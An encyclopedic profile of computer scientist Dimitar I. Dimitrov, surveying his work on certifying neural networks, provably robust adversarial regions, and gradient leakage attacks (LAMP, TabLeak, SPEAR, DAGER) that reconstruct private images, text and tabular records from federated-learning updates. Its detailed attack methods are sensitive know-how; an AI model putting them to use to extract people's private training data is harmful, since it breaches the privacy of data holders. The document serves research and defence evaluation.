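# Dimitar I. Dimitrov: career and research from ETH Zurich to INSAIT in Sofia

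## Education, the Zurich laboratory and early work on certifying neural networks, to 2021

Dimitar Iliev Dimitrov is a Bulgarian computer scientist who works on the privacy and robustness of machine learning. His best-known research is on federated learning, a way of training one model on data that many holders keep to themselves. Much of its appeal is privacy, but Dimitrov and his co-authors have built a series of attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates the holders send in. In *SPEAR* (2024), he and three colleagues recovered batches of up to about 25 images exactly. He took his doctorate at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and is now a postdoctoral researcher at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia.

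### Education and the Zurich laboratory

The dates come from Dimitrov's INSAIT page, *Dr. Dimitar Iliev Dimitrov*. He attended the Sofia High School of Mathematics from 2004 to 2012, then studied computer science at the University of Edinburgh. He spent 2014–2015 on exchange at the University of California, Irvine, and received his BEng in 2016. He lists nothing for the next two years. From September 2018 to May 2025 he was a direct doctorate student at ETH Zurich. A doctorate at ETH generally requires a master's degree, but the direct doctorate is open to students with only a bachelor's, so his six years and eight months there probably include some study that other doctoral students do before they start.

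Martin Vechev, who leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), supervised Dimitrov. According to his SRI Lab page, Vechev also grew up in Sofia and went to the same high school, took a doctorate at Cambridge, and worked at IBM's research centre in New York before joining ETH. He founded INSAIT, the Sofia institute that Dimitrov later joined.

Vechev works on the overlap of artificial intelligence and programming languages. Researchers who study programs have methods for proving that a program can never reach a bad state, without running it on every possible input. Vechev's group applied such methods to smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and to neural networks. In 2018, the year Dimitrov arrived, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr and colleagues, presented DeepZ, a system that proves a network's answers stable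 under small changes to its input. Singh and Gehr later co-authored Dimitrov's first paper. SRI Lab now works mostly on large language models, though it still studies robustness certification and the privacy of federated learning.

A second Dimitar Dimitrov, Dimitar K., took a doctorate in the same lab under the same supervisor. He finished in 2020 with a thesis on concurrency, the study of programs whose parts run at the same time. He, not Dimitar Iliev, won the ETH Medal for an outstanding doctoral thesis, as the alumni list on SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* confirms. The two publication records are easy to mix up because both men wrote papers with Gehr and Vechev, and Dimitar K. has a machine-learning paper from 2018 among his work on concurrency and smart contracts. Dates don't reliably separate the records either, because Dimitar K.'s own page, which omits his middle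 initial, lists a paper from 2024. The bibliographic database dblp lists the two men separately, as *Dimitar I. Dimitrov* and *Dimitar K. Dimitrov 0002*, with a note on each page warning readers not to confuse them.

### Federated learning and how it leaks

In federated learning, several data holders, called clients, train one model together. Training runs in rounds, as Dimitrov explains in his doctoral thesis, *Testing Federated Learning Privacy Through Gradient Leakage Attacks* (2025). In each round, a server sends every client the current model. Each client computes an update from its own data and returns the update without sending the raw data. The server then combines the updates into a new model.

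Clients compute these updates from gradients. A gradient has one number for each model parameter, showing how to change that parameter to reduce the error on some data. Suppose a hospital helps to train a model that predicts days of stay from age and temperature by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results to a constant. For a patient aged 60 with a temperature of 39, the prediction is 2 days too low. Under the usual squared-error rule (half the square of the miss), the gradient is −2 × 60 = −120 for the age weight, −78 for the temperature weight and −2 for the constant. Whoever runs the server can divide the first two numbers by the third to recover the patient's age and temperature. This is a gradient leakage attack by an honest-but-curious server, meaning that the server follows the protocol and only analyses the updates it receives.

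Clients usually compute one gradient from a whole batch of examples, which mixes the individual records together. If the batch also includes a second patient, aged 40 with a temperature of 37, whose predicted stay is 1 day too long, the summed gradient is −80, −41 and −1. The same division now gives an age of 80 and a temperature of 41, which match neither patient.

Differential privacy is a more deliberate defence. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what the client releases, usually by adding noise. If noise changed the first patient's numbers to −131, −70 and −1.2 before the hospital sent them, the division would give 109 and 58. The noise also makes the model harder to train well.

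### What a certificate proves

Dimitrov's first three papers were about a different weakness, the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples. A network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy in which every pixel's value has changed by an amount too small for people to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples but can hardly rule them out, because even a small image has too many near-copies to try. Certification instead proves that the network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a given set. A typical certificate guarantees the label "cat" for every image that differs from a certain cat photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel.

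The DeepZ family of verifiers produces such proofs by abstract interpretation, a technique borrowed from program analysis. The verifier passes the whole set of inputs through the network at once, layer by layer. The true set of values soon has a shape too complicated to track exactly, so at each layer the verifier replaces it with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If the final shape lies entirely on the "cat" side, the proof is complete. If it crosses the boundary, the result is inconclusive, because there may be a real adversarial example or the enclosing shapes may have been too loose.

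How loose they are depends on the kind of shape. The simplest is a box, which records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but the two intervals alone show only that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A zonotope, the shape used in DeepZ, also records how the neurons' values are related. It represents both copies as 0.5 + 0.1*e*, with the same unknown *e* between −1 and 1, so the subtraction gives exactly 0. Zonotopes require more computation than boxes and are awkward to compare with one another.

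### Whole regions of adversarial examples

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used a certifier, which is normally used to show that a network is right everywhere around an image, to show that a network is wrong everywhere in a region. They first posted the work in July 2020 as *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*.

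They started from the observation that an ordinary attack produces a single image, which existing defences can often neutralise. They wanted to find a large connected region of inputs, all made by applying permitted changes to one original image, and to prove that every input in the region fools the network. The permitted changes were either small shifts in pixel intensity or geometric transformations such as rotation and scaling.

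Their method, PARADE, begins by running an ordinary attack many times and fitting a box around the adversarial examples it finds. That box is too big: it also takes in images that the network classifies correctly. PARADE then shrinks it until a proof goes through. Let *t* be the wrong label the attacker wants and *y* any other label. For the current box, the verifier computes a linear function *L* with

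*L*(*x*) ≤ *f*ₜ(*x*) − *f*ᵧ(*x*) for every *x* in the box,

where *f*ₜ and *f*ᵧ are the network's scores for the two labels. *L* is thus a cautious estimate of the wrong label's lead. If its minimum over the box is positive for every rival label, the wrong label wins throughout and the search is over. Otherwise PARADE takes the *L* with the lowest minimum, say −*m*, and looks for the largest box inside the current one on which *L* never falls below −*c* × *m*, for a chosen *c* between 0 and 1. The verifier computes a fresh *L* on the new box, and the cycle repeats.

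The choice of *c* matters because the first *L* is a poor estimate. On a big box the verifier's enclosures are loose, so *L* may be negative even where the wrong label scores well above the others. Setting *c* to 0 would give a provable box in one cut, but would discard much of the area where the network does give the wrong label. With a value nearer 1, each cut removes less and the estimate improves as the box shrinks, so the final region is larger but the search takes longer. Once the remaining shortfall is tiny, PARADE sets the bound to zero and finishes.

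When cutting the box for pixel changes, PARADE maximises the width that remains, summed over all pixels. This is a linear program and therefore quick to solve. The solution tends to fix a few pixels at a single value and leave the rest with a wide range. For geometric changes, which involve only three or four parameters such as angle and scale, PARADE maximises the logarithm of the box's volume, which favours ranges of similar size. The cruder baseline in the pixel experiments shrank every side by the same amount.

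Dimitrov and colleagues tried this on networks for two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures). In the pixel experiments, the ordinary attack succeeded on 194 pairs of an image and a wrong label. PARADE found a proved region of more than 1,000 images for 193 of these pairs, and the baseline did so for 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, the median region held around 10^573 images, and finding one took about two minutes. For combined rotation, scaling and shearing on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the median region held at least 10^599 images and took about 20 minutes to find. Across all nine geometric settings, PARADE succeeded on 356 of 392 candidate regions. The baseline for those experiments, which split the starting region into finer pieces without shrinking them, succeeded on 33 in a roughly similar time.

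A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 10^573 combinations allow an average of only about one and a half possible values for each number. The regions are therefore thin, even though they contain an enormous number of combinations. They add to an ordinary attack more through their guarantee than through their size.

Proving that every image in an adversarial region fools the network rules out failures that sampling can miss. Earlier researchers had relied on sampling, accepting a region as "robust" if nearly all the sampled images fooled the network. Dimitrov and colleagues made 24 such regions, with an average success rate of 95.5%, then tested the small corner of each that was nearest the original image. The success rate there was below 50% in 14 of the regions, including nine where it was zero. Images close to the original are the most useful to an attacker because they are the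 hardest to spot.

The regions also produced stronger attacks on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. The authors measured an attack's strength by how far one can move from the attacking image before the smoothed classifier's wrong answer is no longer guaranteed. Images from the middle of PARADE's boxes scored roughly two to six times as high, on average, as the individual attacks used to build the boxes. The authors guess that the middle of a box has more adversarial examples around it.

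The method has the same limits as its verifier. In 2020 certification did not scale to ImageNet, a large photograph collection used as a realistic test for image classifiers, and the authors named this as the main obstacle to practical use.

### Transformers and shared proofs

The next paper, *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), applied certification to language. It presented a verifier called DeepT at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each word into a vector and repeatedly mixes the vectors, using weights it computes by multiplying vectors with one another. This multiplication makes verification hard because both factors are uncertain. The shape of the uncertainty adds to the difficulty. If an attacker may move a word's vector up to a distance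 *r* in any direction, the possible positions form a ball, and in 100 dimensions the corners of the smallest box around that ball lie 10*r* from its centre. DeepT uses a "multi-norm" zonotope, which adds a second kind of unknown to the ordinary ones. The new unknowns have a joint limit (for example, their squares sum to at most 1), so the shape can follow a ball closely. On average, DeepT certified distances 28 times larger than the best earlier method.

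The authors also certified transformers against attacks that replace words with synonyms. A sentence with 20 replaceable words and two synonyms for each has about 3.5 billion versions. The code release, *DeepT*, covers experiments on film and business reviews, which are commonly used to test whether a network can tell positive reviews from negative ones. On long sequences, DeepT often succeeded where checking every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The multiplication step has remained difficult. Huang, Wei and colleagues proposed new enclosures for the products in this step in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still call the verification of transformers extremely difficult and cite these products as one reason.

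The third paper, *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021), with Dimitrov as third author, reduces the computation verification needs by reusing work between proofs. To prove that no 2×2 sticker can fool a network on a 28×28 digit, a verifier must treat each of the 729 possible positions as a separate proof, but these proofs overlap. A sticker changes four pixels completely, while a standard certificate allows a slight change in all of them, so neither set of images contains the other. A few layers into the network, however, the shape that encloses the sticker's effects often fits inside the shape from the standard certificate. The researchers therefore build one such shape, called a template, and prove once that everything inside it leads to the right label. Any later proof can stop as soon as its own shape falls inside the template. If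 it never does, the verifier continues as usual, so the method loses no reliability or precision.

On one MNIST network, 94.1% of the sticker positions matched a single template, placed at the second and third of seven layers, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates raised the match rate to 95.0% but also raised the time to 3.49 seconds, slower than with no sharing. On CIFAR-10, only about a third of the positions matched. The overall speed-up was between 1.2 and 2 times for stickers and up to 2.9 times for small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness. The paper appeared at the verification conference CAV in 2022.

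The uneven match rates turned out to be a general problem. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues, including Singh, (2026) tested proof sharing on networks trained in six different ways. They traced the variation to neurons whose input may be either positive or negative within the enclosing shape. A verifier loses precision at each of these neurons, and a template has to allow for all of them in every proof it replaces. When the proofs differ in which neurons are uncertain, a template wide enough to cover them all is usually too loose to verify, and trying to use one can make the verifier slower than before. Their tool, FastCert, samples a few proofs to determine whether to use templates and where to put them. On tasks where an attacker may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image, it ran 1.13 times as fast on average as the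 existing method of applying templates.

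## Gradient leakage research with Mislav Balunović and Nikola Jovanović, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Dimitrov turned from certifying networks to attacking federated learning. Over the next two years his most frequent co-authors, apart from Vechev, were Mislav Balunović and Nikola Jovanović, who were also in Vechev's group. Through November 2025, dblp lists six distinct works that Dimitrov wrote with at least one of them. Five are with Balunović and three are with Jovanović, including two with both.

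Balunović won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earned a doctorate under Vechev, according to Balunović's INSAIT profile, *Research Scientist*. Balunović later created MathArena, a benchmark that tests language models on recent mathematics competitions. INSAIT now lists Balunović as a past member who is currently a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Jovanović was previously at Union University in Belgrade. The dblp page *Nikola Jovanovic 0001* lists ETH Zurich as Jovanović's current affiliation and includes 2025 papers on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written.

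### Matching gradients

Dividing one part of the gradient by another, as in the hospital example, fails on most batches and on many kinds of network, so attackers searched for the data instead. The server knows the model and can therefore compute the gradient that any guess would have produced. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues published Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), which starts from random noise and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, write the objective as

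(*x̂*, *ŷ*) = arg min over (*x*′, *y*′) of ‖∇*l*(*h*(*x*), *y*) − ∇*l*(*h*(*x*′), *y*′)‖₂.

Here *x* and *y* are the client's input and label, *x*′ and *y*′ are the dummies, *h* is the network, *l* measures its error, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The attacker sees the client's gradient but not *x* and *y*, and looks for the dummies whose gradient is closest to the client's.

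Quite different inputs can have similar gradients, so later attackers added a preference for realistic inputs. For photographs they often used total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages noisy guesses. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker could work out the label first and then search only for the input. By 2021 these methods had succeeded mostly on images, and mostly where each client sent the gradient of a single example or batch.

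### The best possible attacker

Each of these attacks had its own measure of distance and its own idea of a realistic input, and there was little theory to guide the choice. Balunović and colleagues asked what the best possible attacker would do. They described a defence as a probability distribution *p*(*g* | *x*), which says how likely the client is to send the gradient *g* when the true input is *x*. A second distribution, *p*(*x*), says how common each input is. The attacker succeeds if the guess lies within a distance δ of the truth. The attacker with the best chance of success picks the point *x*₀ that maximises

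∫ *p*(*g* | *x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* within δ of *x*₀.

For real images, nobody knows *p*(*x*), and the integral is too hard to compute. The practical version therefore starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts it to increase log *p*(*g* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*), averaged over points sampled near the current image.

The earlier attacks are approximations of this one. If the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then log *p*(*g* | *x*) is a constant minus ‖*g* − ∇*l*(*h*(*x*), *y*)‖² / 2σ². If every input is also equally likely, *p*(*x*) drops out, and the attack becomes DLG's search for the smallest distance between the two gradients. Inverting Gradients, a stronger attack that Geiping and colleagues published in 2020, corresponds to a *p*(*x*) that gives higher probability to images with low total variation and a *p*(*g* | *x*) based on the angle between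 the gradients.

An attacker should therefore fit the distance measure to the defence. Dimitrov and his co-authors tested this on single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, scoring reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error. In one test, the client set a random half of the gradient to zero and then added Gaussian noise. Against an untrained network, the fitted attack averaged 18.4 decibels on MNIST and 20.7 on CIFAR-10, while the best of three standard distances reached 16.7 and 18.7. When the client only added noise, either Gaussian or Laplacian, the fitted attack had no real advantage. This also follows from the theory, since squared distance already suits Gaussian noise and absolute distance already suits Laplacian noise.

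They also broke three defences whose designers had shown them resisting known attacks:

- Soteria alters the gradient of one layer. The attacker can leave that layer out and match the rest, trying each layer in turn if need be.
- PRECODE inserts a random step late in the network but leaves the first layer's gradient intact. On a fully connected network, the division from the hospital example then recovers the image perfectly.
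- ATS distorts the training images in ways chosen to make a trained network leak less. An untrained network leaks anyway, and Inverting Gradients recovered large parts of the images in the first rounds.

In the tests of Soteria and ATS, images generally became harder to recover as training went on. The authors therefore recommended testing defences throughout training, because a server can attack in the first round.

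### Text

An attacker can't adjust a dummy word gradually, as they can a dummy pixel's brightness. DLG and a later attack called TAG therefore adjusted the vectors that represent words inside a language model, then looked up the nearest real words. The attacks often recovered many of the right words in the wrong order, because rearranging a sentence may barely change its gradient. They also had no equivalent of total variation to favour natural sentences.

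Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to supply that preference. Their attack alternates between two kinds of search. It first adjusts the vectors for 75 steps to bring the gradients together, with a penalty that keeps the vectors about as long as those of real words. It then tries 200 random rearrangements, which swap two words, move a word or a run of words, or shift the start of the sentence to the end. It keeps the one with the lowest value of

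*L*_rec + α*L*_lm,

provided that this improves on the current order. *L*_rec is the quantity the first search reduces, *L*_lm is lower for text that GPT-2 rates as more probable, and α sets the balance between them. "Nice weather is" and "weather is nice" may fit the gradient equally well, but GPT-2 assigns the second a higher probability. The attack then returns to adjusting the vectors, starting from the new order.

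The targets were versions of BERT, a language model widely used at the time for classifying text. The clients were training it to judge whether sentences were grammatical (the CoLA dataset) or whether film reviews were positive (SST-2 and the longer Rotten Tomatoes). The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the labels and sentence lengths, arguing that an attacker who didn't could try all the possibilities. On single CoLA sentences, LAMP scored 89.6 out of 100 for recovering individual words, compared with 78.9 for TAG. The gap was much wider for pairs of neighbouring words, which depend on word order. The table gives those scores for the standard BERT model, using the better of LAMP's two distance measures in each case.

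| Dataset | Attack | Batch of 1 | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | TAG | 10.2 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA | LAMP | 51.9 | 31.4 | 21.8 |
| SST-2 | TAG | 18.9 | 16.1 | 12.3 |
| SST-2 | LAMP | 57.4 | 45.8 | 32.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TAG | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LAMP | 16.3 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

One of the reviews read "i also believe that resident evil is not it." TAG reconstructed it as "resident . or. is pack down believe i evil", and LAMP as "i also believe that resident resident resident evil not it ." Longer reviews remained hard to reconstruct, especially in batches.

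Rearrangement accounts for only about half of LAMP's lead over TAG on single CoLA sentences. Without it, LAMP still scored 29.6 for word pairs because of its other changes. Rearranging without GPT-2 scored 26.6, slightly worse than not rearranging.

Adding noise to the gradients was a poor defence against LAMP in these tests. The strongest noise tested cut the classifier's own quality score on CoLA from 0.557 to 0.364, yet one version of LAMP still scored 29.4 for word pairs, down from 47.5 without noise.

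### Federated averaging

Most attacks up to this point relied on the client sending a gradient computed at parameters the server knew. In practice, most federated learning uses federated averaging (FedAvg), in which the client trains for a while before replying. It splits its *N* examples into batches of size *m* and takes one training step per batch:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the batch at the old parameters),

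where η is the step size. After a full pass through the data, called an epoch, it shuffles the examples into new batches and starts again. When it has finished *E* epochs it sends back only the final parameters. With 50 images, batches of 5 and 10 epochs, the client takes 100 steps, and the server sees none of the 99 sets of parameters in between. The case of one epoch with a single batch is called FedSGD. It is easier to attack, but practitioners seldom use it because it requires so much communication.

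In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022), Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues described an attack that simulates the client's training. The attacker runs all 100 steps on dummy images, compares the resulting parameter change with the real one, and uses automatic differentiation to trace the mismatch back through every step to the pixels. Each epoch has its own dummy images, so this example uses 500 for 50 real images.

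These copies should agree from one epoch to the next, but the client's shuffling hides which copies belong together. Dimitrov and his colleagues therefore penalised differences between epochs in a quantity that doesn't depend on order, such as the average of all the client's images. For CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, they replaced the plain average with the pixel-by-pixel maximum of randomly filtered images. At the end, the attacker matches the most similar dummy images across epochs and averages them.

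The attack also requires the number of images the client has in each class. An existing method estimated these counts from statistics of the network at its starting parameters, but those statistics go out of date as the client trains. Dimitrov and colleagues computed the statistics at the start and end of the client's training and assumed they changed evenly in between.

They simulated 100 clients with 50 images each, drawn from FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and CIFAR-100, all training a small, initially untrained image network. The attacker knew the batch size and the numbers of images and epochs. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it scored above 20 decibels on FEMNIST or 19 on CIFAR-100. After 10 epochs with batches of 5, the full attack recovered 48.5% of the FEMNIST images and 46.0% of the CIFAR-100 images. An attack that treated the whole update as a single gradient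 recovered 7.2% and 0.6%, respectively.

That baseline is weak, and simpler simulations did much better on handwriting. One that treated each epoch as a single large batch recovered 45.8% of the FEMNIST images, and another that reused the same dummies in every epoch recovered 43.6%. But neither reached 9% on CIFAR-100, where most of the improvement came from giving each epoch its own dummies. That change recovered 43.2% of the images even without the order-blind penalty.

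More local training did not always protect the client. When the attacker knew the class counts, the success rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 9.1% after one epoch to 55.2% after five, perhaps because each image had influenced the update several times. With single-image batches and 500 steps, the full attack recovered only 21.4% on FEMNIST and 6.7% on CIFAR-100. On FEMNIST with known class counts, adding noise cut recovery from 65.5% to 17.2% and lowered the network's accuracy moderately, from 70.1% to 66.1%. Research on attacks against FedAvg continues. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) also assumes an attacker who sees the parameters before and after local training.

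### Tables of personal data

Hospitals and banks keep much of their data in tables, which mix numbers such as age with categories such as sex. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022), with Dimitrov as third author, adapted gradient leakage to such tables. A network usually receives a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, and a gradual search can't jump from one such row to another. TabLeak lets the dummy hold any numbers and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. The search can then move smoothly from, say, 60% "male" to 90%, and the category with the largest share is taken as the answer.

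The results depend heavily on the random starting point, so TabLeak runs the search many times. Because different runs may return the same people's rows in a different order, the attack matches the rows of each run to those of the best run, then takes the median for every feature.

Repeated runs also address a difficulty peculiar to tables. A failed reconstruction of a photograph looks like noise, but a wrong age or occupation looks as plausible as the right one. TabLeak measures how far the runs agree, using entropy. For a category with *D* possible values, of which value *i* appears in a share *p*ᵢ of the runs, the score is

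*H* = −(1 / log *D*) × Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

The score is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they are spread evenly. If ten runs split nine to one between two values, it is about 0.47. An attacker can rank features by this score without knowing any of the true data.

TabLeak reports tests on four datasets, including Adult, a set of US census records, usually against an untrained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. On Adult with batches of 32 and known labels, TabLeak got 79.3% of the features right, compared with 66.6% for Inverting Gradients and 58.0% for guesses drawn from the overall frequency of each value. At a batch size of 128, its accuracy was 71.4%, about ten points better than guessing. In the quarter of features on which the runs agreed most, accuracy was about 94%, while in the bottom quarter it was 63% for categories and 42% for numbers. The 94% may partly reflect columns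 in which most people share a value, since these are easy to get right without any leak.

TabLeak also worked on FedAvg when combined with the simulation method. For a client with 32 records that took 40 local steps, it recovered 73.7% of the features, while Inverting Gradients did no better than guessing.

More reassuringly, TabLeak did worse than guessing against a linear model, the kind in the hospital example, at a batch size of 32. Adding noise also reduced accuracy far less than it had for text. On Adult, at the same batch size, a modest amount of noise brought TabLeak down to the level of guessing and lowered the network's accuracy only from 84.6% to 84.4%. Smaller batches needed more noise. The defence also lacked the formal guarantee of differential privacy, because the researchers did not limit the size of the gradients before adding noise.

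### Malicious servers, fairness and privacy audits

All these attacks assume an honest-but-curious server. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues found that a malicious server, which departs from the protocol, can steal data even from large batches while avoiding the checks that would expose earlier malicious-server attacks. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024 and already lists Dimitrov at both INSAIT and ETH.

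Dimitrov also worked on fairness guarantees and on a tool for testing differential privacy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, considered the case where one organisation prepares data and others train classifiers on it. FARE uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same description. By counting the members of each group in each cell, it can bound, with 95% confidence, how much any classifier's rate of positive decisions could differ between two groups. In one test on health data, the measured difference was 26.2 percentage points and the bound was 39.1. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same descriptions, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none exceeded the bound. Lokna, Paradis and colleagues (2023), in *Group and Attack*, with Dimitrov as third author, built Delta-Siege, a tool that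 looks for cases where software fails to provide the differential privacy it is supposed to. It found vulnerabilities, several of them previously unreported, in most of the software frameworks they examined.

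## Exact reconstruction and the doctoral thesis, 2024 to 2026

An attacker who searches for data whose gradient resembles the client's usually gets an approximation and can't easily tell how close it is. Researchers had reconstructed single examples exactly but generally assumed that this was infeasible for larger batches. Dimitrov and three colleagues overturned that assumption with SPEAR, which they posted in March 2024 and presented that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. SPEAR lets an honest-but-curious server recover whole batches exactly, without knowing the labels or what kind of data to expect.

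The three colleagues were Maximilian Baader, Mark Niklas Müller and Vechev. Baader had worked with Dimitrov on the 2021 transformer verifier and was still at ETH Zurich in March 2025. Baader also co-authored DAGER, GRAIN and SPEAR++, the three papers that followed SPEAR. Müller worked on SPEAR and DAGER.

### How SPEAR separates a batch

SPEAR attacks a linear layer followed by ReLU. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds the results to a constant, its bias. ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero. When a neuron's total is negative for an example, a small change to its weights doesn't change the output, so that example contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. In an untrained network this happens about half the time.

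Suppose the hospital's network has 200 neurons in its first layer and the batch consists of the same two patients as before, aged 60 and 40 with temperatures of 39 and 37. About 50 neurons respond only to the older patient, 50 only to the younger, 50 to both and 50 to neither. The server divides each neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient. The result is 60 and 39 for every neuron that responds only to the older patient, and 40 and 37 for those that respond only to the younger. Neurons that respond to both give a mixture, such as 50 and 38, but the proportions vary from neuron to neuron, so the server can identify the real patients by looking for results that recur.

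This shortcut fails on bigger batches. With 20 examples, only about one neuron in 52,000 responds to exactly one of them. SPEAR instead looks for groups of neurons that are all inactive for the same example. It relies on the fact that the layer's weight gradient *G* is a product of two matrices:

*G* = *D* *X*ᵀ.

*X* holds the *b* inputs of the batch, one per column. *D* has a row for each neuron and a column for each example, and each entry measures how the error changes with that neuron's total on that example. ReLU makes about half of these entries zero. Every row of *G* is a weighted sum of the same *b* inputs, so the rank of *G* (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most *b*, however large the layer.

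The server sees only *G*. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits it into two matrices *L* and *R* of the right shapes, but these are scrambled versions of *D* and *X*ᵀ. Dimitrov and colleagues proved that exactly one *b* × *b* matrix *Q* unscrambles them:

*D* = *LQ* and *X*ᵀ = *Q*⁻¹*R*.

The proof requires *D* and *X* to have full rank, and the batch size to be no larger than either the number of neurons or the number of values in each input.

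To find a column of *Q*, SPEAR picks *b* − 1 rows of *L* at random and computes the direction *q* that gives zero when multiplied by each of them. If the corresponding neurons are all inactive for the same example, *q* is that example's column of *Q*, apart from its scale. The server can't see which neurons were inactive, but it can test the guess by multiplying all of *L* by *q*. A correct *q* gives a column of *D*, in which about half the entries are zero, while a wrong one gives a mixture of several columns, with far fewer zeros.

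SPEAR collects directions that pass this test, selects *b* of them and uses the bias gradient to fix their scale. It then runs the reconstructed inputs through the layer and checks that the inactive neurons match the zeros in *D*, so the server can tell whether the reconstruction succeeded without seeing the true data.

### What the search costs

If half the entries of *D* are zero, the chance that *b* − 1 random rows are all zero for a given example is 1 in 2^(*b*−1). The chance of finding any one of the *b* examples is *b* times as high, which agrees with the leading term of the formula in the paper. But the server has to find all *b* examples, and towards the end most of those it finds are repeats, so the expected number of attempts is about (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*b*) × 2^(*b*−1).

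| Batch size | Chance of isolating a given example | Chance of isolating any example | Expected attempts for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 51 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1.9 million |
| 25 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 671,000 | 64 million |
| 100 | 1 in 6 × 10^29 | 1 in 6 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^30 |

The paper's estimates are somewhat higher than the simple formula's because they allow for groups with redundant rows. For a batch of 16, the estimate is about 180,000 attempts, compared with 111,000 from the simple formula. A graphics processor can test 10,000 groups at once, so millions of attempts are practical. On a layer of 2,000 neurons, the measured number of attempts matched the theory. A layer of 200 neurons needed about 20 times as many attempts. The success rate on that layer fell from 99% at a batch size of 20 to 63% at 24, as more batches hit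 the cap of two billion attempts.

According to the abstract, the practical limit for ImageNet photographs is about 25 per batch. In the main ImageNet test, SPEAR recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 up to numerical error, taking two to three minutes for each, even at 720 × 720 pixels. The reconstructions scored about 125 decibels. In a similar comparison, Inverting Gradients, which was given the labels, scored 19.6.

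These results come from a fully connected network, a type rarely used for photographs. On VGG16, a convolutional network designed for images, SPEAR could recover only the inputs to the first linear layer, deep inside the network. A further search turned those inputs into approximate images.

A rough reconstruction can speed up SPEAR by suggesting which neurons were inactive. Using reconstructions from Inverting Gradients, SPEAR recovered all ten test batches of 50 images and six of ten batches of 100. In the four batches it failed to recover, it found more than 97 of the 100 directions.

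*SPEAR++*, a NeurIPS workshop paper by Alexander Bakarsky, Dimitrov, Baader and Vechev (2025), presents an attack that works without the hints. It starts from a random *q* and adjusts it to reduce the sum of the absolute values in *Lq*, which favours directions with many zeros. On a layer of 4,000 neurons, the attack recovered every test batch of 100 or 150 images. At 210 images, it recovered 77% of the batches with one optimization method and 7% with another. Layer width still limits the attack. With 1,000 neurons, it recovered at most 41% of batches of 100 images and none of 150.

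### From images to text

The rank argument doesn't depend on ReLU, so it also applies to the linear layers inside transformers. Text gives the attacker another advantage, because a language model's vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) is finite. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test every token in turn.

Ivo Petrov, the first author, studied at Cambridge and began a doctorate in Vechev's group at INSAIT in September 2024, a few months after the paper appeared. INSAIT's page on Petrov still lists him as a doctoral student. Petrov and Dimitrov have since worked together on GRAIN, TIGER and research on mathematics with language models.

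GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. If a batch contains 391 tokens, the gradient of the first attention layer normally reveals the 391-dimensional space that their vectors span. A vector from outside the batch is very unlikely to lie in that space, just as a randomly pointed arrow is unlikely to lie flat along a given sheet of glass. DAGER measures how far each candidate token's vector is from the space and keeps the tokens whose vectors are almost inside it. In one experiment with 32 sequences, this cut the possible first tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A second check, using the next layer's gradient, left only the 32 correct ones.

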